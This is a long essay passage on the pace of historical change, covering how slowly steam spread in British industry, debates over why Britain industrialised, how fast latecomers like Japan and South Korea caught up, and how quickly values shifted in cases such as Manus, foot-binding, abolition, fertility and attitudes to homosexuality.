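*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) shows how slowly British industry took up James Watt's improved steam engine. Watt patented it in 1769, the year of Arkwright's water frame, and popular accounts often treat the two as a single event. The costs below are in the money of the day. They are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except in 1760, when the engine is an older type used in mining.

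| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Until 1830 steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, about a fifteenth of that growth in 1800–30. It added 0.20 points a year between 1830 and 1850 and 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a great deal of coal. High-pressure engines burned about two-fifths as much, but they needed stronger boilers and were not profitable in textile mills until the 1840s. Steam's greatest effect on productivity came at least 80 years after Watt's patent, a lag about twice as long as that of electricity in the United States.

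Railways spread much faster. The first major line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track and all its main routes. Railways account for 0.16 of the 0.20 points that steam added in 1830–50. By 1830 Britain already had ironworks, engine builders and six decades of experience with Watt's engine and its successors, so railways are a good example of a long wait followed by a short transition. But they were only one technology, and the economy around them changed more slowly.

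### Dear labour, useful knowledge or old markets

Economic historians disagree about why Britain industrialised when it did. Robert Allen attributes it to prices. British wages were high, capital was cheap and coal was very cheap, so machines that saved labour by using fuel or equipment were profitable in Britain when they would have lost money elsewhere. His best example is the spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine that let one person spin several threads at once. Allen estimates that buying one in the 1770s would have returned 38 per cent a year in England and 2.5 per cent in France, and would have lost 5.2 per cent in India.

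Crafts finds Allen's argument appealing but incomplete. The spinning jenny would have been worth buying even at French wages if it had cost as little in France as in England. The high price of machines, and perhaps a shortage of people who could make them, may therefore have held France back as much as low wages did. English wages were also high enough to have made the jenny profitable by 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it. Harley adds that Allen explains Britain's growing wealth by its existing wealth, without explaining how it first became wealthy.

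Joel Mokyr sees knowledge as the main cause of the industrial revolution. In his account, the Enlightenment encouraged people to experiment, work on practical problems and publish what they learned, and Britain had skilled craftsmen who could turn the results into working machines. This would explain why invention continued after the first breakthroughs, whereas earlier bursts had died away.

Patents provide some support. Crafts reports a ranking of English patents from 1702 to 1841 by importance, in which half of the top 0.5 per cent came before 1795, while half of all the patents came after 1823. The great inventions came first, and many more lesser ones followed about a generation later. It is harder to show that the lesser inventors owed much to the Enlightenment, because they may have learned their skills in factories and crowded towns. British governments were also slow to act on enlightened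 ideas. They kept the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, until the 1840s, and refused to pay for primary schools.

The case for markets begins with Britain's lead in agriculture. Harley notes that around 1840 agriculture and mining employed 25 per cent of British workers and produced 25 per cent of national income. Other European countries at a similar level of income typically had 54 per cent of their workers in these sectors but got only 37 per cent of their income from them. British factories had no comparable lead. In 1871 German manufacturing workers produced 93 per cent as much as British ones, although the German economy as a whole produced only 60 per cent as much per worker.

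Britain gained its advantage in farming between the early seventeenth and the mid-eighteenth century. Harley attributes it to markets for land and labour that went back to the Middle Ages. English tenants had to compete for their farms, so a productive farmer could expand and an unproductive one might lose his land, whereas French peasants had customary rights that were hard to take away.

A better-known institutional theory, from Douglass North and Barry Weingast, credits the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown and made property more secure. But growth seems to have begun before then. In the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity rose by 34 per cent between 1600 and 1680, and its growth rate barely changed afterwards, from 4.2 per cent a decade in 1640–80 to 4.5 per cent in 1680–1810. Secure property may still have helped to keep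 growth going.

### Necessary, or only earlier?

All these conditions came before the factories, but that does not show they were necessary. The ideal test of each would be a country that lacked only that condition and failed to industrialise as a result. Holland comes closest. It had high wages, well-developed markets and productive farms, but no coal industry like Britain's. Its productivity grew by 0.64 per cent a year between 1540 and 1620, which according to Broadberry was faster than Britain managed at any time in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. Productivity then fell sharply, and it showed no upward trend over the whole period from 1540 to 1800. High wages and good markets were evidently not enough. Coal may have made the difference, but the two countries also differed in other ways, and a single case cannot rule those out.

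Energy records provide a more direct test of whether coal was necessary. Between 1560 and 1850, annual energy from all other sources in England and Wales grew about two and a half times, from 58 to 146 petajoules, while coal rose from 7 to 1,689. Wood, wind, water and muscle could not have filled that gap, so coal was necessary for an economy the size of Britain's in 1850. It was less important at the start, at least in cotton, so a condition can be necessary to complete a transition without being necessary to start it. As Crafts points out, the major advances in textile machinery were first designed for other kinds of power. Water power still matched steam in 1830.

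Another test is timing, since change should come soon after the last missing condition arrives. High wages do badly on this test because they were in place by 1650, about a century before the spinning jenny, and medieval markets do worse. But a delay does not prove that something else was missing. Crafts argues in *Industrialization* that a favourable environment may have given only a small chance of a key invention in any one year. If that chance was 1 per cent, the average wait would be a hundred years, with a 22 per cent chance of waiting more than 150. A historian could easily mistake some of the changes during that wait for preparation.

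Part of Britain's long wait to industrialise may have been luck, which weakens the inference that the transition would be short once it began. If so, the length of the wait is a poor measure of how well prepared the country was. Holland had centuries of commercial development and a long burst of productivity growth but no industrial revolution. States formed independently in six places, so those cases can at least be compared, but only Britain industrialised without an example to follow. The preconditions view is more convincing for single technologies such as railways, where historians can identify the missing parts and when each became available.

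### Britain's three clocks

The industrial revolution took far longer than a few generations to arrive in Britain, on any reasonable count. Productivity growth started in about 1600, nearly 170 years before the patents of 1769, and the wait was about four centuries if we count from the decline of serfdom after the Black Death.

The transition time of 75 to 120 years is more accurate. By 1850 coal supplied 92 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales, and about 45 per cent of British workers had jobs in industry, though much of the shift into industry came before the factories. Counting from 1769 to 1850 gives about 80 years, or three generations. Steam had its greatest effect on productivity around 1870, and counting to that date gives a century. Both figures fall within the range, but they are four or five times as long as Rostow's take-off.

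Dating the start of the transition to 1600 makes it at least 250 years long instead. The later date is better, because growth in the seventeenth century was not yet distinctive. Song China and the Dutch Republic had also prospered for long periods before their growth faltered, and in 1750 nobody could have known that Britain would be different.

Britain industrialised first, so it has no catch-up time for industry as a whole, but in cotton it was a latecomer. Before mechanisation, its manufacturers could not compete with Indian cloth in an open market. They knew from that cloth what they wanted to make and that people would buy it, and only had to find a cheaper way to make it.

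## Why did latecomers need decades where pioneers needed centuries?

Every country that industrialised after Britain could study British mills, hire British mechanics and buy British machines. This should have made industrialisation faster, and the figures show that it did, though how much faster depends on what one compares.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 1991* has the best-known comparison of how long successive countries took to double their output per person. Newer national accounts change some of the figures.

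| Country | Period | Years to double | Years on newer accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1780–1838 | 58 | roughly 100 |
| United States | 1839–86 | 47 | – |
| Japan | 1885–1919 | 34 | about 43 |
| South Korea | 1966–77 | 11 | – |
| China | 1977–87 | 10 | probably more than 10 |

Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per person rose by only about 40 per cent between 1780 and 1838. Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025), in *How Did Japan Catch-Up with the West?*, also lower the estimates of Japan's early growth, and interpolating between their figures moves the end of the doubling from 1919 to about 1928. For China, Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* uses a reconstruction by the economist Harry Wu, whose growth rates since the 1950s are generally below the official ones. The countries stay in the same order under these lower estimates,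 and the ratio between Britain and Korea rises from about five to one to about nine to one.

Part of that contrast comes from comparing countries at different levels of income. In *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, the American economist Robert Lucas (2007) uses a fairer test, taken from Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott. They timed how long each country took to raise income per person from $2,000 to $4,000, in 1990 prices. The early leaders, including Britain and the Netherlands, took more than 50 years, while countries that reached $2,000 only after 1950 took 10 to 20.

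On this measure, latecomers were three to five times as fast as pioneers. Pioneers needed "centuries" only if we count their waiting time but not the latecomers'. Even the fairer test overstates how fast latecomers were, because it covers only the 50 countries that had reached $4,000 by 1990 and leaves out those that stalled before reaching it.

### The advantages of backwardness

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic explanation in essays collected in 1962. He thought a latecomer could develop quite differently from the pioneers, whereas Karl Marx had written that the industrial country shows the less developed one its own future. A latecomer could skip stages and adopt the newest machinery, and the further behind it was, the more proven techniques it had to choose from. Gerschenkron called this the advantage of backwardness.

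Gerschenkron also argued that latecomers could find substitutes for what the pioneer had needed. British manufacturers drew on private wealth that had built up over generations. German industry relied more on large banks, and Russian industry on the state. Rostow had treated the preconditions for growth as a stage that every society passes through. If Gerschenkron was right, some of Britain's preconditions were necessary only for the first country to industrialise, and later countries could save the time it had taken to build them.

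*European Patterns of Development in Historical Perspective* (Prados de la Escosura, 2007) tested part of this by comparing investment, schooling, trade, employment and birth rates in 18 European countries between 1850 and 1990. After allowing for income and population, it found that latecomers tended to develop differently. This supports Gerschenkron on the path latecomers took, but it is weaker evidence about their speed, since a different path isn't necessarily faster.

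### One follower, step by step

Lucas turned the advantage of backwardness into a rule that anyone can calculate with. In his first version, in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000), a follower grows at the leader's 2 per cent a year plus a term that rises with the gap between their incomes. The later version multiplies instead of adding:

follower's growth rate = 2 per cent × (leader's income / follower's income)^*θ*

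The number *θ* measures how readily knowledge flows from one country to another. Lucas fitted it to western Europe's growth between 1960 and 2000 and got about two-thirds. With that value, a country with an eighth of the leader's income starts out growing at 2 × 8^(2/3) = 8 per cent a year. The table follows such a country, using Lucas's figure of $12,000 for the leader's income in 1960.

| Year | Leader's income | Follower's income | Follower as share of leader | Follower's growth rate |
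|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12,000 | $1,500 | 13% | 8.0% |
| 10 | $14,700 | $2,950 | 20% | 5.8% |
| 20 | $17,900 | $4,970 | 28% | 4.7% |
| 40 | $26,700 | $11,200 | 42% | 3.6% |
| 100 | $88,700 | $63,700 | 72% | 2.5% |

The leader needs 35 years for every doubling, while the follower's first doubling takes about 10 years, its second 14 and its third 18. The follower's growth rate falls over time, whereas in hyperbolic growth it rises, so anyone who projects a latecomer's early growth rate forward will badly overshoot.

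Lucas's rule also explains why later starters doubled their incomes faster, without assuming that anyone had become better at learning. The leader keeps growing, so a country that reached $2,000 in 1960 was much further behind it than one that reached $2,000 in 1900, and under the rule it grows faster as a result. With *θ* at 0.5, which Lucas thought fitted the longer record best, the earlier country takes about 31 years to reach $4,000 and the later one about 17. The shrinking doubling times in the World Bank's list are therefore weak evidence that change itself is speeding up.

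The simple rule implies that the very poorest countries should grow fastest, and they plainly do not. Lucas questions who in a largely illiterate farming society could absorb the new technology, so he makes the inflow of knowledge depend on the share of people working outside traditional agriculture. In the revised model, a country that starts at $830 a person with 80 per cent of its workers on farms falls further behind for five years. Its growth peaks at just over 5 per cent after 25 years, and it needs more than a century to reach half the American level. These results are for a country with open trade throughout and no wars or crises.

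### Japan after 1868

The Meiji government, which took power in Japan in 1868, brought in railways, telegraphs, spinning machinery and foreign teachers, and modelled its schools, army and laws on Western ones. Japan was less poor at the start than older accounts suggested, according to Broadberry and colleagues, who find that in 1874 it was 34 per cent richer than the economist Angus Maddison had estimated. This moves Japan from thirteenth place to seventh in a list of 15 countries, the other 14 of which are on Europe's poorer edge.

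Japan's national accounts show that the Meiji reformers inherited a growing economy. Output per person had risen by about half between 1721 and 1874, and most of that growth came before 1868. Japan also already had large cities, a national trade in rice and cloth, and officials used to surveying land and collecting taxes. By common estimates, two-fifths or more of boys were getting some schooling, though far fewer girls were. The accounts cannot show how much each of these conditions mattered.

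Japanese income grew more slowly than Britain's, falling from two-thirds of the British level in 1600 to about a quarter in 1874. It began to catch up only after 1890.

| Year | Japanese income as share of British |
|---|---|
| 1890 | 29% |
| 1925 | 42% |
| 1955 | 35% |
| 1970 | 90% |
| 1990 | 114% |
| 2008 | 96% |

Japan took about a century from the Meiji reforms to come close to British incomes. Farming employed 62 per cent of its workers in 1890, 42 per cent in 1955 and 16 per cent in 1973. Britain's transition took 80 to 100 years on the dates used earlier, so Japan, the first Asian latecomer, was hardly faster overall, although war delayed it by perhaps two decades.

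Japan's famously fast growth came at the end of that century. Between 1955 and 1970 its output per person grew by a factor of three and a half, doubling about every eight years. Few people expected this. According to the World Bank, a 1947 Japanese government report found that productivity was falling and industry was priced out of world markets, and raised the possibility that the country might become a permanent burden on the rest of the world. But by 1955 Japan had generations of industrial experience, and much of its earlier growth seems in hindsight to have prepared it for the boom.

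Low wages helped Japanese firms survive the long period of learning. In 1901 Japanese industrial wages, measured against the price of what the workers made, were about 11 per cent of the British level. Japanese workers produced far less than British ones, yet labour costs per unit of output stayed around two-thirds of Britain's until the 1930s. Firms could therefore sell abroad long before they had mastered the techniques. The techniques also required investment. Capital per worker was little more than a tenth of the British level in the late nineteenth century and about a third by the 1930s.

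### South Korea after 1960

South Korea in 1960 was poorer than Japan had been in 1874. By the figures Lucas uses, income was $770 a person and two-thirds of workers were in farming. In his model, an open economy in that position grows at 4 per cent a year, rising to nearly 6 per cent by the mid-1970s. Korea grew faster, doubling its income per person in the 11 years from 1966, an average of more than 6 per cent a year.

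Korean firms copied foreign technology by buying machinery and licensing designs, first for textiles and later for steel, ships, cars and electronics. They sold much of the output to richer countries. The government protected and steered them, so Korea was "open" only in a loose sense. Lucas notes that his definition of openness leaves plenty of room for Korean mercantilism.

The preparation for South Korea's rapid industrialisation is easier to miss than the growth itself. *Industrial Catching Up in the Poor Periphery 1870-1975* (Williamson, 2011) finds that Korean industry, under Japanese rule, was already growing faster than German, American and British industry between the two world wars. By 1960 most South Korean children went to primary school. A land reform about a decade earlier had turned tenants into owners, and the state had inherited a centralised administration from the colonial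 period.

Counting from 1960 therefore leaves out about forty years. It is less certain how much of the colonial industry South Korea inherited. Japanese firms had owned and managed much of it, many of the heavy plants were in the North, and the Korean War destroyed much of what remained. The skills of factory and office workers would have survived better than the buildings.

Korea had both the preconditions and somebody to imitate, so its case cannot show which of the two made it quick.

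### Early arrival, thin use

New techniques now reach poor countries far sooner than they used to. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) traced 25 technologies across 132 countries, building on Comin's earlier work with Bart Hobijn. They separated the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much of it the country ends up using relative to its income. On a graph of a technology's diffusion, a longer lag shifts the curve to the right and a lower intensity shifts it down.

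The average adoption lag was 121 years for steam and motor ships, 50 for the telephone, 16 for personal computers and 7 for the internet. Lags shrank everywhere, and fastest outside the West, but the gap in how intensively Western and non-Western countries use new technologies widened. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries use a technology invented in 1820 about two-thirds as intensively as Western ones do, and one invented in 1980 less than a third as intensively.

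Two pairs of countries illustrate how adoption lags have shrunk while gaps in use have widened. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted computers 11 years after the United States. Relative to income, though, Britain used about two and a half times as much modern shipping as Indonesia, and the United States used about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

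Some of the fall in lags comes from the method. The internet dates from 1983 in these data, so no country could yet have a hundred-year lag for it. The intensity estimates for young technologies are also less certain, because they project where use will settle from its first few decades. But if the trends are roughly right, when a technology arrives is a poor guide to when it changes a society. When Comin and Mestieri Ferrer added both trends to a model of growth, it reproduced 80 per cent of the widening in the income gap between rich and developing countries since 1820.

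### Countries that did not catch up

Many poor countries failed to catch up with rich ones, so access to proven techniques cannot have been enough. Argentina had reached 80 per cent of British income by the 1920s. But according to the World Bank, Latin America's average income fell from 52 per cent of the industrial countries' level in 1950 to 31 per cent in 1989, and sub-Saharan Africa's from 11 to 5 per cent. In Williamson's figures, Chilean industry gained rapidly on the leaders between 1870 and 1890, then lost ground over the next two decades.

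Lucas attributes most such failures to policy. He compares Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay with Italy, Spain and Portugal. The two groups had similar incomes in 1950. Southern Europe then joined an open European market, while the South American countries other than Chile kept their trade barriers, and the gap between the two groups widened steadily. Across 112 countries, most of those he counts as open grew about as fast as his rule predicts.

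The evidence for openness has gaps. Lucas admits that the European data cannot separate the effects of trade policy from those of central planning, because all the open countries were in the west and all the closed ones were communist. Indonesia, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Thailand were open but fell far short of the simple rule's predictions, which is why he added farming to the model. China counts as closed in the same data, yet it doubled its income in little more than a decade. Openness probably helped, but it also seems to be a proxy for other things, such as a government able to keep its commitments and a workforce able to use what the country imports.

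Korea shows how fast a poor country can catch up, but these failures mean that the average poor country of the period progressed more slowly. A forecaster who treats Korea as typical is choosing a case already known to have succeeded, and will overestimate the usual speed.

### From followers to the frontier

The record of catch-up is strong evidence that people, firms and institutions can absorb a very large change within a lifetime. A Korean born in 1940 could have grown up in a farming village and retired from an electronics company. But because Korea's engineers were working with proven techniques, their success is little evidence that anyone can discover unknown ones at that pace.

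There is no sign that latecomers keep growing as fast once they reach the frontier. Lucas notes that the leading economies have grown at close to 2 per cent a year since the nineteenth century, through every wave of invention. Japan's output per worker grew by 7.3 per cent a year between 1955 and 1973, by 3.4 per cent from 1973 to 1990 and by 1.1 per cent from 1990 to 2007. An ageing population and a financial crash account for part of that slowdown, but Lucas's rule also predicts that growth will slow when a country has run out of things to copy.

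Someone who doubts even the first claim can cite another calculation by Comin and Mestieri Ferrer. If the pace of invention rises permanently, as it did in the industrial revolution, while the delay before adoption and the intensity of use stay the same, income takes about 120 years to get halfway to its new path, compared with 14 years in the standard growth model. On this view, societies take centuries to absorb change, and Japan and Korea are outliers.

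The calculation describes average behaviour, though, and the claim is only that fast absorption is possible. Japan and Korea, both well documented, are enough to establish that. It is harder to say whether the whole world could do the same at once, because Japan and Korea sold goods to richer countries and bought machines from them, and the world as a whole has no richer trading partner.

The second claim, that catch-up is no evidence about discovery, can also be challenged, because discovery may not have been what made the pioneers slow. Steam made its largest contribution to British productivity about a century after Watt's patent. If Britain spent that century learning to use what it already had, the latecomers' record is relevant, because it shows how far that kind of delay can shrink. But British engineers kept inventing throughout the century, and the engines that finally transformed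 industry were later, high-pressure ones.

The argument becomes stronger if machines produce working techniques faster than people can put them to use. Even the richest countries would then be latecomers, with a stock of proven methods they had not developed themselves. Korea would be a reasonable precedent for how quickly they might adopt those methods, though not for how quickly the discoveries would come. Even for adoption, Korea's pace would be an optimistic guide, because its engineers could visit whole industries that were already running, with suppliers, customers and trained workers in place, and a new technique from a laboratory has none of these.

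## Can values and ways of life change within a generation or two?

The best-known evidence that people can change their values within a lifetime comes from the Manus, a seafaring people of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea. The American anthropologist Margaret Mead worked among them for eight months from 1928 and returned for six months in 1953, as Geertz recounts in *Margaret Mead* (1989). In *New lives for old* (1956), she wrote that they had "skipped over thousands of years of history in just the last twenty-five years". The essayist Roger Sandall admired her argument but thought her too optimistic, because many people see a better way of life and still decline it.

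### What changed on Manus

In 1928 about two thousand Manus lived in houses on stilts over shallow lagoons, and no leader could unite more than two or three hundred of them. A household kept the skull of a recently dead kinsman, whose ghost protected the family and punished its wrongdoing with illness. Marriage required the two families to exchange food and valuables for years. According to *The Paliau Movement*, an entry in CDAMM, an online dictionary of millenarian movements, couples often spent their early married life repaying the relatives who had financed the marriage.

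By 1953 the Manus had moved ashore, into villages with houses in straight rows like an army camp. They wore Western clothes when they had them, worshipped in a Christian church of their own and settled village business by a show of hands. They had publicly given up the marriage exchanges and the séances they used to hold to consult their ghosts.

The model came from the American army, which captured the islands from Japan in 1944 and built a huge base there. Worsley (1957), in *Margaret Mead*, says that about a million American troops passed through islands with at most 14,000 inhabitants, or about seventy soldiers for every islander. According to *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith, 2021), the islanders watched black Americans operate powerful machines, and many concluded that black New Guineans could live as white people did.

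Paliau Maloat, who had risen to the highest rank open to a local man in the colonial police, set out the programme for these changes. When he came home in October 1946, he told the islanders to unite their villages, treat men and women as equals and abolish the marriage exchanges. Many younger men had reason to listen, because their elders had been taking the young men's wages from work abroad and spending them on other people's marriages. Most of the changes Mead saw in 1953 had therefore happened within seven years.

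Mead concluded that changing a whole way of life at once is easier than changing it piece by piece, because each custom supports the others. Colonial officials generally thought change should be slow, to spare people distress. Manus marriage shows how Mead could be right. A man who wanted to save for a business could not easily keep his money while relatives were entitled to claim it for a wedding, and if he broke his obligations to them he risked punishment by a ghost. Dropping the marriage exchanges, the debts and the belief in ghosts together would remove the conflict.

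### What Mead did not see

The British anthropologist Peter Worsley objected that the change among the Manus had come from outside, through an invasion on a scale that few other communities would ever experience. Mead herself had written that the Manus would probably not have changed fundamentally without one. This limits what the case can prove, because the Manus were copying a way of life that others had already built. They took seven years to catch up, after decades of colonial rule, wage labour and missionary work. Worsley also complained that Mead never explained what changing a "whole pattern" involves.

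The more damaging evidence came from Mead's own research assistant, Theodore Schwartz. In early 1947 a prophet named Wapei announced that the dead would return within days, bringing all the goods white people enjoyed. Villagers threw their possessions into the sea, and some of these seafarers even destroyed their canoes. The islanders called the episode the Noise, and it was over within three months. Mead disapproved of the Noise and treated it as a departure from Paliau's sober reforms. But Worsley noticed that near the end of her book she credits its enthusiasm with enabling the whole group to accept the new pattern.

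In March 1954, about three months after Mead had left, Schwartz and his wife, Lenora Shargo, discovered that villagers were again holding séances and preparing for the dead to arrive with goods. The villagers had hidden this completely from Mead. Schwartz later recalled her saying before the trip that "what the world needed was a success story". He published his own long account, *The Paliau movement in the Admiralty Islands, 1946-1954* (Schwartz, 1962), and kept returning to Manus until 1995.

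The islanders had changed their houses, clothes and marriages in seven years, but many still believed that prosperity came from the spirits. In a review of *Like Fire*, Jaap Timmer thinks that Schwartz and Smith overemphasise this way of thinking and give too little weight to the islanders' ability to build new institutions. Paliau's career gives this criticism some support. He pressed for an elected local council, became its first president and later won two terms in the territory's assembly. But in 1973 he surprised Schwartz by dancing in full traditional dress, and in 2015 some of his followers still hoped for freedom from work, illness and death.

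Mead was right that behaviour can change quickly across a whole way of life. Her claim that this is easier than piecemeal change is less well supported, because she could not compare the Manus with a similar people who had tried to change piecemeal.

### How a change of values spreads

The slowest way for a population's values to change is through older people dying and being replaced by younger people who think differently. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people form their basic values before adulthood and mostly keep them. Those who grew up amid war and shortage continued to put order and stable prices first, while those who grew up secure cared more about free speech and having a say. In six west European countries, people with the first set of priorities outnumbered those with the second by about four to one in 1970. By 2000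 the two groups were roughly equal.

This process, generational replacement, has a speed limit:

yearly rise in support = (support among new adults − support among those who die) / years of adult life

If adult life lasts 60 years, and 80 per cent of new adults support something that only 20 per cent of those who die supported, support among all adults rises by one percentage point a year. It takes 60 years to rise from 20 to 80 per cent.

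A convention can change much faster, because people follow it largely because others do. Gerry Mackie, another political scientist, applied this idea to China in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). Parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed that girls with natural feet could not marry respectably, and a family that stopped on its own would only have hurt its daughter's chances. Suppose parents rate the harm of binding at 6 and the harm of never marrying at 10, and that a girl with natural feet has a chance of marrying equal to the share of families who would accept her. They do better to stop binding when

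10 × (1 − share of families accepting natural feet) < 6

which is true once the share passes 40 per cent. At 39 per cent every family still has reason to bind, and at 41 per cent every family has reason to stop. If 41 families in a hundred pledge together, they can cross the line in a day, without any of them changing their minds about how much binding hurts.

The economist Timur Kuran described a third route in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People who fear punishment or disapproval often hide what they think, which he calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before that person will. The table is based on an example of Kuran's with ten people.

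| | Thresholds of the ten people | Number who end up speaking out |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| After one threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

Before the change, one person speaks out and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. After it, the person whose threshold is now 1 joins in. That makes two speakers, which is enough to bring in the next person, and so on until only the most cautious person is still silent. Public opinion has reversed because one person became slightly braver, and an outside observer could not have told the two groups apart in advance.

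Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months afterwards whether they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76 per cent said it had totally surprised them. But private discontent had been building for years. A sudden shift like this can follow a long build-up that few people see.

### Foot-binding

Foot-binding lasted about a thousand years. When a girl was around five to eight, her mother began folding her toes under the sole and wrapping the foot tightly so that it stayed small. Emperors banned the custom in the seventeenth century, but families ignored the bans.

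Foot-binding in China disappeared quickly. In 1929 the sociologist Sidney Gamble surveyed over five hundred families in Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing. He found that 99 per cent of the women over 40 had bound feet and that none of the girls under ten did. Families had gone from binding almost every girl's feet to binding none in about thirty years. Generational replacement alone cannot explain this, because nearly all the mothers who stopped binding their daughters' feet had bound feet themselves.

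Mackie gives much of the credit to pledge societies. A British missionary founded the first one in Xiamen in 1874. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first because it meant that unbound girls would have men to marry.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a rival explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with about 1,800 elderly village women. Girls in these villages spun yarn, wove cloth and did other handwork from an early age, and their families needed the income. Footbinding kept a restless child sitting at her work. When factories began to sell cheap yarn and cloth, a young girl's spinning was worth little and her parents lost a reason to bind her feet. Bossen and Gates think the campaigners, mostly educated townspeople, hardly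 reached the countryside.

In a related study of more than 7,000 rural women, Melissa Brown, Bossen, Gates and a colleague (2012) found that bound feet did not generally help a woman marry into a richer family, which weakens the popular idea that binding was a way to marry up. The finding is less of a problem for Mackie, whose argument requires only that parents feared a daughter with natural feet would struggle to marry at all.

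The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters allow. In the example above, suppose that a bound girl's handwork is worth 3 to her parents. The net harm of binding falls from 6 to 3, and the share of families who must accept natural feet before a family gains by stopping rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Cheap factory yarn would remove the value of the handwork and bring that share back down to 40 per cent. Economic change would then determine roughly when a district became ready to stop, and the convention would explain why its families stopped almost together. If so, the collapse took a generation but could not begin until factory yarn had displaced the girls' work.

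### The abolition of slavery

Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1787, when a small group in London, most of them Quakers, founded a committee against the slave trade. The table lists some of the main legal steps that followed.

| Legal change | Year | Years since 1787 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain bans its slave trade | 1807 | 20 |
| Britain abolishes slavery in most of its colonies | 1833 | 46 |
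| United States abolishes slavery | 1865 | 78 |
| Brazil becomes the last country in the Americas to do so | 1888 | 101 |
| Saudi Arabia abolishes slavery | 1962 | 175 |
| Mauritania becomes the last country to do so | 1981 | 194 |

Britain's change took less than two generations, and the Americas' took just under four. The whole world needed about seven.

Change was also slow before 1787. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery in 1688, but the Quakers of the Philadelphia region, a small religious community that prided itself on its conscience, did not forbid their members to own slaves until 88 years later, in 1776.

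After that, opinion moved quickly in Britain. The historian Seymour Drescher counts 519 petitions to Parliament against the slave trade in 1792, with about 390,000 signatures. People who sign a petition are rather like the speakers in Kuran's example, since they can see how many others agree with them. But the law could change without slave owners changing their minds. Parliament paid them £20 million in compensation and made most of the people it freed keep working for them as "apprentices" until 1838. Ending slavery in the United States took a civil war.

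Laws against slavery did not always end it. Mauritania abolished slavery in 1981 but did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007, and some people there still live in hereditary servitude. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 28 million people worldwide were in forced labour in 2021.

Abolition has also been reversed. France freed the slaves in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, and France abolished it again only in 1848. In 1944 more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them forced to, although slavery had long been unthinkable there. A change in values that lasts for generations in ordinary times can still fail to restrain a government that rejects it.

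### Smaller families

Birth rates provide the best numbers on how fast private life can change. According to Our World in Data, Britain took 95 years, from 1815 to 1910, to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three. Iran made the same change in ten years, from 1986 to 1996.

That comparison overstates how much faster Iran was, because British fertility fell and then levelled off before its main decline began in the late 1870s. The main decline, from roughly five children per woman to two, took about fifty years. *The Fertility Transition in Iran* (2009) puts Iranian fertility at 5.5 in 1988 and 1.9 in 2006, so a similar fall took less than twenty years. Iran was perhaps three times as fast as Britain, which is close to the advantage that latecomers had in doubling their incomes.

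The reasons are similar too. British couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence, and in 1877 a court tried Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a pamphlet on contraception. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon argue in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (2023) that publicity from the trial made it acceptable to discuss limiting family size. They find that births fell sharply soon afterwards in Britain and among people of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa. Iranian couples had modern contraceptives, which the government supplied free through rural clinics after 1989 with the approval of leading clerics. Iranian fertility had also begun to fall in the 1970s, before the 1979 revolution interrupted the decline, so the later fall was somewhat less sudden than it appears.

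A fall in births does not always mean that people want fewer children. If half of all children die young, a couple needs six births to raise three adults, but if nearly all survive, three births are enough. A fall from six to three could therefore happen with no change in values. A fall from three to below two, as in Iran, is harder to explain by child survival. Iranians have not gone back to large families, even though the government cut its support for family planning in 2012 and restricted contraception further in 2021. Across the world, falling birth rates helped to end the long acceleration of economic growth, because societies no longer had more children as they grew richer.

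### Attitudes to homosexuality

Gallup's polls found that support among Americans for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021, an average of 1.7 points a year. If adult life lasts 60 years, generational replacement could produce that rise only if every new adult supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died had opposed it. Neither was true, so many people must have changed their minds.

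In a statistical analysis of surveys from 1988 onwards, the sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed roughly two-thirds of the change to shifts within age groups and one-third to the arrival of younger ones.

Polls can exaggerate a change in attitudes if people learn to give the acceptable answer, so Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji (2019), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, used a test that is harder to fake. Volunteers on a website sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Those who sort faster when "gay" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good" show an implicit bias. In 4.4 million American tests taken between 2007 and 2016, implicit bias against gay people fell by a third, while the bias people openly admitted fell by about half. The fall appeared among old and young, and among conservatives and liberals. An update found that implicit bias had fallen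 by 65 per cent by 2020.

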